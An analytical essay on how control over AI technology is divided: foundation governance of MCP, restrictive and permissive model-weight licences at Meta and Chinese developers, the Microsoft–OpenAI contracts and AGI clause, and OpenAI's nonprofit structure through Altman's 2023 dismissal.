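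Companies share technical control of MCP more than they did at PyTorch. Anthropic's David Soria Parra, who helped create the protocol, remains its lead maintainer. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer and sits on the foundation's board.

The two companies have worked together on at least one substantial addition. MCP Apps, released on 26 January 2026, lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, David Nalley (2026) credits the foundation's neutral governance with making this possible, though as chair of its board he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The foundation was less than seven weeks old when MCP Apps was released, and MCP Apps drew on software that OpenAI and independent developers already had, so some of the cooperation may well have started before the foundation existed.

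The foundation had 146 members by late February 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* reported more in May. By October the foundation hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). These numbers show that companies want to be involved, but a count of who writes the code, like the one Yue and Nagle made for PyTorch, would be better evidence of whether they have invested in the projects.

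### What a membership fee buys

Critics of such foundations argue that paid membership replaces one company's control with that of several. The Agentic AI Foundation's fees and seats give this charge some force. It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* gives the launch fees and membership, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 additional members in February. Together they give this picture:

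| Membership | Fee | Members in February 2026 | Seats on the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8 | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | 36 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $10,000 | 102 | None of their own |

The Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Members* page promises them influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new technical projects. The page also lists Platinum membership as unavailable, so a newcomer can't buy a guaranteed seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join as associates for free.

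Members' power doesn't closely follow how much they contribute. If every member paid the listed fee, the 36 Gold members would contribute $7.2 million and the eight Platinum members $2.8 million. The Platinum members, whose main advantage is that they joined first, would provide about a quarter of the income but hold eight of the nine seats.

Platinum members also have influence below the board. According to Nalley, a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Seven working groups, on subjects such as security and agents' identities, make recommendations to the board and the committee. Members of every level can join them, but Platinum and Gold members supply the chairs. The committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, which is transparency in West and O'Mahony's sense, but observers have no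 vote.

In mid-2026, the board's makeup was largely what these rules would suggest. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed people from Amazon Web Services, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Bloomberg. Zhong Wu of Shopify, an online shopping company, represented the Gold members. The page listed nobody from Block, even though Block had donated one of the first three projects.

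Whether this is a problem depends on whom the arrangement is supposed to protect. For a company that builds on MCP, eight owners are much better than one. If Anthropic tried to change the protocol to favour Claude, Google or Microsoft would probably object, and they have the votes to act on their objection. The code also remains open, so a dissatisfied member can develop its own version. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, was thinking of the danger of control by one company when he said that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property".

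Rivalry offers less protection when the large members want the same thing. They might all prefer a design that suits big cloud companies, or a quick release over a slow security review. MCP has a security problem of this general kind, because agents and tools can connect without registering with each other first. Nalley acknowledges that attackers can trick users into granting access they shouldn't, and says the maintainers are working on solutions. The members have good commercial reasons to fix the problem, since business customers won't use agents they can't trust. But people whose data an agent leaks have no seat in the project's governance, so they can't use one to push for an earlier fix.

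In September 2026 the Gates Foundation, a large charity, became the Agentic AI Foundation's first philanthropic member and took a board seat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*. Until then, only companies had held seats on the board. The Gates Foundation's role is to speak for low-income countries and communities far from where companies make these decisions. It can raise concerns that the other members would overlook, but it will need support from several companies to win a vote. The board also has authority only over the donated projects, while the companies that sell the models agents run on keep control of them.

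## Model licences: permission to use without a vote

Companies that sell AI models rarely share control of them, but they let other people use the models under a licence. Some licences only let customers send requests to a model on the owner's servers. Others let anyone download the model's weights and run it on their own machines. Neither kind gives the user a vote on what the owner does next.

### Three kinds of licence

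With paid access, the owner keeps the weights and customers pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Meta first charged businesses for one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, in July 2026. Quartz (2026) lists its price as $1.25 per million tokens sent and $4.25 per million received. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* page lists a later version at $0.10 and $0.20, on condition that Meta can train its models on what customers send and receive.

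Other owners publish the weights but restrict who may use them or for what purposes. The most generous publish them under a standard permissive software licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use, change and sell the work for almost any purpose if they keep the legal notices.

| Licence | What the owner earns | What outsiders may do | Who can change the terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
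| Paid access (Muse Spark 1.1) | Fees, and sometimes customers' data | Send requests and use the answers, within the owner's rules | The owner, unless a contract prevents it |
| Downloadable weights with restrictions (Llama 2) | Fees from any company that needs a separate deal, and wider adoption | Run and adapt the model, apart from barred users and uses | The owner, for later versions; a user who breaks the terms can lose the licence |
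| Permissive licence (Muse Glimmer, a small Meta model) | Nothing directly, though adoption may help its other products | Run, adapt and sell the model | The owner, for later versions only |

### A clause aimed at rivals

Meta charged nothing for Llama 2 when it released the weights in July 2023, but the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required companies to get special permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Meta could refuse for any reason. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, pointed out that Snapchat had reached 750 million users that year and that TikTok and WeChat were probably over the limit too.

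Meta counted a company's users only in the month before Llama 2's release. A start-up that later grew to a billion users would not have needed permission, so the clause seems meant to exclude existing rivals rather than to share in new companies' success. Meta also barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve other large language models. Anyone who sued Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringed their intellectual property would lose the licence.

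These terms suited Meta, which relied on advertising for its income. It lost little by giving Llama 2 away, but it could have lost advertisers if another social network had used the model to attract more users. Andrew Cornwall, a Forrester analyst whom Robison interviewed, thought a free model would also make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. Meta was fairly frank about its interests. Osborne quotes Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, as writing that "openness isn't altruism".

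### The argument over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of the term, disagreed. According to OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, an open source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity. Llama 2's licence discriminated against groups by using a user threshold to shut out very large companies, and against fields of activity by banning a long list of uses. Meta kept the user threshold in its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, OSI criticised the newer licences for adding restrictions, such as excluding people in the European Union.

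Companies can gain from calling a model open source, because developers trust open source projects and like to work on them. Critics call it "open-washing" when a company seeks this goodwill without accepting the rules of open source. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other leading language models of recent years. Some people defend licence restrictions as a way to prevent misuse. That is a reasonable case for banning weapons development, but it does not explain a rule based on how many users a company has.

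OSI has since written a separate definition for AI, which also requires developers to give detailed information about their training data. Llama didn't meet that definition either. SiliconANGLE (2024) suggested that Meta withheld details of its training data partly because publishers and authors were suing the company over copyright. An Apache licence resolves the complaints about restrictions on users and uses, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls that model open source. But the licence doesn't oblige Meta to describe the training data.

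### Meta's choices in 2026

For three years Meta differed from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which generally keep their most advanced models closed (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, a change of strategy that Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported. Meta began selling access in July and partly returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

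Meta made two larger releases in October. It released the more advanced model, Muse Wonder, as a proprietary model. Three days later it published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under a new licence with restrictions. Meta now uses all three kinds of licence and generally gives outsiders fewer rights over the models that could earn it more.

Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the new terms let developers adapt the model or build it into their own software free of charge. Developers must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in a year.

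The restriction has changed with Meta's sources of income. In 2023 Meta was protecting its advertising business from other social networks. By late 2026 it was also selling access to its models, and a cloud company hosting Muse Spark Open could take those customers.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as other reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed. Faridi (2026), in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, links the model to Meta's efforts to earn subscription income. Meta could have both motives. Security might explain why Meta withheld its strongest model, but it doesn't explain why large hosting companies need a deal to sell a weaker one that anyone can download.

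### Why Chinese developers release weights

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the company's statement that developers anywhere could download, run and adapt the model for internal research or to create products for end users. Moonshot gave no reason in the statement for allowing this.

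Moonshot's business suggests a commercial reason for publishing K3's weights. The company sells subscriptions and paid access, at about a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Three days after launching K3, it had to turn away new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own computers, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. This is a journalist's reasoning, not Moonshot's, but it fits the company's situation well.

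If other companies host the model, however, they also collect the fees. Moonshot's licences have become stricter on this point. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, which added to the MIT licence a requirement that products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. For K3, a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs Moonshot's agreement before it can resell the model as a cloud service. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Less than three months later, Meta adopted the same figure for the same kind of customer.

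MiniMax, based in Shanghai, went further with its M2.7 model. According to the developer site BestHub, use is free only for personal projects, non-profit organisations and non-commercial research. The site links the stricter terms to cloud companies that had begun selling cheap programming subscriptions based on open models. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), published in September 2026, says that Moonshot, MiniMax and another developer, Zhipu, are turning open source licences into a way to charge.

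Alibaba has more ways to earn money from a free model, since it also sells cloud computing, and developers who run the free weights might rent its machines to do so. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max in August, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for overseas customers, and promised to release the weights the following week. According to the article, published in the state-run *Global Times*, the aim is to cut costs and remove barriers for developers.

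The strategy has won Chinese developers many users. Xinhua cites figures from Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, showing that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. The agency presents the strategy as help for less developed nations, and it may be, but companies that need foreign customers would have a good reason to give models away even without that aim.

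### Leaving with a copy

Anyone who downloads a model can stop dealing with its owner and still keep it. This removes much of the hold-up risk, since the owner can't raise the price of a copy that already runs on someone else's machines.

A licence for one model does not cover the next. When Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, companies that had built products on Llama could keep using it, but they had no right to the new weights and no formal way to object. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) had distinguished access to a model from governance of it, and had warned that Meta could stop releasing models or tighten its licences whenever it chose.

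A copied model also loses value faster than copied software. A few good programmers can keep a copied program up to date, but matching the next generation of models takes another very expensive training run. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper and very popular. In March 2026, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined. These variants can be excellent at a particular task, but they build on whatever Alibaba chose to release.

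Even running a large model is expensive. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the model as one people can run at home, on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will instead use a hosting company, which can change its terms, but they can choose between hosts. Seven platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release.

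Users probably get more protection from competition between model owners than from old copies. Moonshot and Alibaba were releasing large models while Meta was still holding Muse Spark back, so dissatisfied Llama users could switch. This protection lasts only as long as some well-funded company finds it worthwhile to release weights. In May 2025, according to Tan and colleagues, developers were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month. Models from two non-profits had far fewer downloads, with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B.

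### Why foundations host software and not models

Osborne observed in 2024 that companies had released models but never transferred one to a neutral foundation for open governance. In the large releases of 2026, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba likewise published weights but kept control of what they build next. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given projects to the Agentic AI Foundation, but none was a model.

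Osborne offered two tentative explanations. One is that nobody has worked out how to govern a model openly, because models are complicated and cost a lot to develop and maintain. The other is that companies releasing a model mainly want people to adopt it, which they can achieve without giving up control.

The second explanation fits the evidence from 2026 well. Some chip makers seem to have held back from PyTorch until Meta shared control of it. But Muse Spark Open came out with optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, although Meta had given none of those companies a vote. Much of the optimisation work goes into general software that can run many models, so a chip maker probably risks little on any single model. If the support comes anyway, the owner gains nothing by sharing control. This also helps explain why Meta kept control of Llama 2 even though it was not selling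 the model.

Money is also a serious obstacle, because a foundation that received a model's weights would have to pay for the next version. If every member of the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026 had paid the listed fee, the total would have been about $11 million, roughly 1% of what a leading model cost to train two years earlier.

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, shows that hundreds of researchers can build a large model together if someone else pays. They developed it in a collaboration called BigScience and released it in 2022. Hugging Face coordinated the work, but the project did not depend on selling the model. Tan and colleagues note that the French National Centre for Scientific Research supported BLOOM and that the researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer.

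BigScience's licence also banned harmful uses, so such restrictions don't have to come from a commercial motive. The licence had no clause against large competitors. Unlike a company, BigScience had no customers whose payments could fund increasingly expensive successor models. Open governance of a model therefore looks possible, but it needs a public or charitable funder willing to keep paying.

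### Watching a model or examining it

The choice of licence also affects safety. The owner of a hosted model can monitor requests, block a user who asks for help with a cyberattack, fix a fault for everyone at once, and withdraw the model. But outsiders usually see only the model's answers, so they can't study its inner workings, and the owner may change the model between tests.

Once the weights are public, researchers can examine them without asking permission and repeat each other's tests on the same version. Clegg argued that outside developers would find problems that a company's own teams would take much longer to find. This is a real benefit, but it is incomplete because the most powerful open models still come with few details of their training data or evaluation procedures, as Tan and colleagues found. When researchers do find a fault, the owner can't repair the copies that people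 have already downloaded.

A licence gives a developer little control over how people use its model. People who break Llama 2's terms must delete the model if Meta ends their licence, but Meta can't see what they do on their own machines and relies partly on others to report violations. A ban on military use may deter a large company with lawyers but won't stop a criminal.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would run without the protections built into Meta's own services. Someone with the weights can remove those safeguards by training the model further. Meta said the model met the company's own thresholds for release and published detailed results alongside it, but the full evaluation report was still to come, so outsiders could read it only after the release had become irreversible.

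Owners can reduce the risk by hosting a model before releasing it openly and watching how people misuse it. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 for about ten weeks before it released the open version. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3, and Alibaba planned to wait about a week with Qwen3.8-Max. A longer wait also gives the owner more time as the only seller, so waiting can be both safer and more profitable. A company short of computing capacity, however, has a reason to release sooner.

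According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's chief executive promised in August that, as a further check, the company's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. Directors might stop a manager from releasing a model too early. But they answer to the shareholders of a company that benefits from the release, and the people a model might harm have no part in choosing them.

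## Investor and cloud contracts: the case of Microsoft and OpenAI

Most people who use a published model accept its licence as written, but a partner that pays billions of dollars can negotiate. Microsoft put about $13 billion into OpenAI from 2019 onwards and never had a vote on its board, but their contract prevented OpenAI from changing its corporate form in 2025 without Microsoft's agreement. The two companies have rewritten that contract several times as OpenAI's need for money and computing has grown.

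### How a contract gives influence

OpenAI at first hoped the partnership would spare it from commercial pressure. It wrote in its July 2019 announcement that it needed a lot of capital for computing, and that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its technology to Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, according to a GeekWire account based on more than 200 court documents.

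Three years later OpenAI was trying to increase its sales. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told her that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming. The next investment could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales team and built up its business with corporate customers. Venture capital firms often write such targets into their contracts, but this one seems to have been informal. Microsoft could enforce it without a vote by declining to invest again.

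As the only cloud supplier, Microsoft also affected how fast OpenAI could grow. In early 2023, ChatGPT had reached the limit of its computing capacity at 6 million daily users, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Although Altman was already hoping to launch a paid version within weeks, he asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when OpenAI should start charging. Nadella replied that sooner was best, but his advice probably changed little.

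The licence gave Microsoft a different kind of strength by letting it carry on without OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which responded by preparing to hire OpenAI's staff at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Shortly after the dismissal, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", a remark that FTC staff quote in their study of AI partnerships. Altman then asked Nadella and his colleagues about candidates for a new board, and they rejected some of them. No publicly known term of the contract gave Microsoft a say over directors, but it had this influence because it could have taken over much of OpenAI's work.

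These documents come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and GeekWire cautions that they are a partial record selected to support his claims. They may make Microsoft look more powerful than it was day to day.

### The right to refuse a restructuring

Microsoft's strongest formal right was a veto. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, certain "Major Decisions" needed the approval of the limited partners, the outside investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm. These decisions included changes to the arm's structure, payments to the partners, and any merger or dissolution. They did not include releasing a model or setting a safety threshold. The partners' votes depended on how much money they had contributed, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the total, so the others could not form a majority without it.

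Microsoft's veto became valuable in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. A group led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had made its financing conditional on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, up to $10 billion was at risk. A Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the restructuring.

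Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's bank estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank estimated $353 billion. FTC staff cite reports that Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at $92 billion. A fixed claim equals a larger share of a less valuable company, so each bank's estimate probably favored its client. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment diluted to about 27%.

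That stake was worth about $135 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that set the $92 billion target, which the stake's value exceeded by roughly half.

This resembles the hold-up that Hart describes, with the roles reversed. In 2019, Microsoft had good reason to want protection against a restructuring that would reduce the value of its investment. By 2025, OpenAI had a deadline and other investors waiting, so Microsoft could ask for something in return for its consent. Microsoft also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. The restructuring went ahead, and Microsoft's veto increased its share of the gains.

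### Three versions of the agreement

For years, Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology depended on whether that technology counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. The original contract excluded AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that its nonprofit's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology".

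The companies have since replaced these terms twice. OpenAI (2025) set out the first revision on 28 October 2025, and Microsoft set out the second on 27 April 2026. The table's first column covers the arrangement from 2019 onwards, which also changed in some details before 2025.

| | Original terms | 28 October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | No decision mentioned |
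| What then ends | Microsoft's rights to new technology, since its licences exclude AGI | Microsoft's exclusive rights, the revenue share, and access to confidential research methods (which ends in 2030 at the latest) | Nothing announced; payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider and has exclusive rights to some models | Microsoft keeps an exclusive licence, and developers' access to the models runs only on its Azure cloud; OpenAI may buy computing elsewhere | None, though products normally appear first on Azure |
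| Revenue share | Payments in both directions | OpenAI pays until the panel verifies AGI, over a longer period than before | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Length of the licence | Pre-AGI technology only, with an end date before 2032 | Models and products through 2032, including those after AGI | Models and products through 2032 |

The companies did not publish the percentages. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. Particle News reports that OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion. At that rate OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion, about nine times its 2025 revenue, so the cap matters only if OpenAI keeps growing quickly.

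### The end of the AGI clause

The original 36-page contract became public as an exhibit at the Musk trial. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves a lot open to dispute, including how to count "most" work and how much human help a "highly autonomous" system may receive.

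People who see the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission can point to its origin. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the clause was meant to keep AGI out of commercial use. OpenAI could take Microsoft's money to develop ordinary models without promising Microsoft the most powerful one. The contract could not specify in advance which system would count as AGI, so it left that decision to OpenAI's board, which had no duty to make money for Microsoft. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the nonprofit kept a residual right of control over the technology that mattered most to it. On this view, when fixed dates replaced the clause, Microsoft's rights stopped depending on how powerful the technology had become.

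The clause's vagueness gave the board discretion but caused problems for both companies. Microsoft had to plan products and data centres years ahead, while OpenAI alone could make a declaration that ended Microsoft's access to new models. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. For OpenAI, using the clause would have risked a dispute with its main supplier of computing. When the companies dropped the trigger, Microsoft gave "certainty" and "greater predictability" as reasons in its announcement.

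The companies seem to have tried to make the AGI clause's trigger measurable. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report about an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If the report is right, the clause had become a weaker safeguard well before it ended, because OpenAI could have withheld its technology from Microsoft only once that technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

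The October 2025 terms weakened it much further. Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", though the companies did not explain who would judge what was appropriate. A finding of AGI could no longer keep OpenAI's most powerful models from Microsoft before 2032. It would mainly have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, which helps explain why Microsoft wanted someone else to check.

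Edwards (2025) notes in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the panel's decision would have greatly changed how the companies shared technology and revenue. At least on paper, this was a form of shared governance, since outsiders would have held power over a decision worth billions of dollars. But when the companies announced the panel, they named no members and gave no criteria. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining its arrival were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they announced new terms that did not mention the panel.

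Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and the trade press drew the same conclusion. The April announcement doesn't mention the confidential research methods, so the panel may still have a small role there.

Each interpretation is partly right, but they apply to different dates. The safeguard mostly disappeared in October 2025, when Microsoft obtained rights to models after AGI. The clause that ended in April 2026 was mainly a commercial trigger, and an awkward one, so its removal harmed the mission less than the headlines suggested. The remaining safeguard is the licence's expiry in 2032. Microsoft can use AGI under the existing licence if OpenAI builds it before then, but will need a new agreement if OpenAI builds it later.

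### What OpenAI gained from other clouds

OpenAI could buy computing from other cloud providers before it could freely sell access to its models through them. Six days after the October 2025 restructuring closed, it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. But the software interfaces that developers use to send requests to OpenAI's models still had to run on Azure, so a company that kept its data and programs on AWS could not get the same direct access there.

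Amazon's planned investment made this restriction more costly. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes the deal that OpenAI and Amazon announced in February 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS would become the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, and OpenAI would buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

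On the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement explaining how the deal fitted their existing contract. Microsoft would still host all "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, which a model answers without any memory of earlier requests, even if they came through Amazon. It would also receive its share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Amazon, which was preparing to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, therefore could not host the company's basic service.

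According to The Decoder, OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS led directly to the new negotiations because Microsoft was concerned that the plan might break the Azure contract. Foley writes that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. The April terms settled the matter by letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider.

Amazon had announced its investment two months before the April terms, so OpenAI did not need them to attract the investment. But they made the partnership more useful to both companies. Amazon could sell more of OpenAI's products, and OpenAI could reach AWS customers without asking them to use a competitor's cloud. OpenAI also depended less on a single supplier. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had written in January that working with several providers gave the company "compute certainty".

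In return for this freedom, OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's Azure sales. It still owes Microsoft part of its own revenue, and its products still normally launch first on Azure. It has also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, in addition to its commitments to Amazon. Even without an exclusivity clause, these purchases limit what OpenAI can do, because it has to earn or raise the money for them.

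Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Early in 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to the end of September, which was 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox brought in. Microsoft has lost its exclusive rights but still has a strong interest in OpenAI's sales. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thinks Microsoft is reducing this exposure by also working with Anthropic.

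### The same rights in other partnerships

Microsoft's arrangement was unusually large, but many of its terms were not unique. The FTC staff compared it with Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using confidential documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. They hid which company had agreed to many of the terms, but their January 2025 report still gives a rough idea of how common each one was:

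| Right of the cloud company | How common it was in the three partnerships |
| --- | --- |
| Shares in the developer or a claim on its profits | All three |
| A share of the developer's revenue | All three according to press reports; internal documents confirmed several |
| A commitment by the developer to buy cloud services | All three |
| Access to the developer's technology | More than one |
| Limits on the developer's dealings with other clouds | More than one |
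| A chance for its executives to consult with or advise the developer | At least one |
| An exchange of employees with the developer | At least one |

The spending commitments could return most or all of an investment to the investor. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. A September 2023 contract also required Anthropic to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years, which matched the first $4 billion of Amazon's investment. The staff call this "circular spending". It lowers the investor's risk. One cloud company also noted that it could sell the machines' capacity to others or use the machines itself if its partner ran out of money.

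Access to technology and information can also turn an investor into a better-informed competitor. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until it could build competitive models itself. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one tracked its partner's revenue weekly. Some of these exchanges helped both sides, as when engineers improved the cloud company's chips for the developer's models. But the developer was also teaching a possible rival that it relied on for computing. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned in the agency's press release that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and reveal sensitive information.

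The staff's summary of key terms includes neither a veto over restructuring nor a trigger based on AGI. Similar clauses may exist elsewhere, since the published report redacts many details. But these two look particular to OpenAI, which had a nonprofit in charge and later wanted to change that structure. The staff did not find that any company had broken the law. The report covers only three partnerships involving two developers, so it can't show what terms smaller AI companies accept.

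Anthropic also had a choice between two large cloud investors, which OpenAI lacked in its early years. Both investors reportedly held non-voting shares, and neither could be Anthropic's only source of computing. Amazon was still named primary cloud provider and obtained a large spending commitment, so having a second supplier did not remove a cloud company's influence. But it gave Anthropic an alternative when a contract came up for renewal, which OpenAI did not have until Microsoft relaxed its exclusive rights.

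## OpenAI: nonprofit control under growing capital needs

OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to raise more money. Each time, investors got a better claim on its profits, while a nonprofit kept the right to choose the people in charge. Microsoft was therefore negotiating with a company whose directors formally answered to a charity. In November 2023, those directors struggled to use their power against people who had a lot of money at stake.

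### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI depended on donations. Supporters pledged $1 billion but had given only about $130 million by 2019, according to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous website about OpenAI's ownership.

That was far too little for the computing OpenAI wanted to buy. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could accept investment, including Microsoft's. The nonprofit's board controlled the new arm, and investors' profits were capped. For the first investors the cap was 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it.

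If one of these investors put in $10 million, the cap would be $1 billion. The investor would keep all of a $400 million share of the profits, but if the share came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion of it. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, as a company that built AGI might. Microsoft had a tighter cap, reportedly $92 billion, or about seven times the $13 billion it invested.

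### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. Three directors had resigned earlier that year, leaving six, so four votes were enough. The votes came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman learned of the decision five to ten minutes beforehand.

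Nobody had the formal power to overrule the directors who removed Altman. Yet he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of those directors were leaving.

The employees had the most obvious leverage. About 745 of the 770 signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had turned against his own decision. OpenAI could not have trained its next model without them. Many also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. The letter doesn't show how many signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many were thinking of their shares.

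Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return, according to press reports at the time. They had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but the company needed their money. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable by preparing to hire them and announcing a new research team under Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

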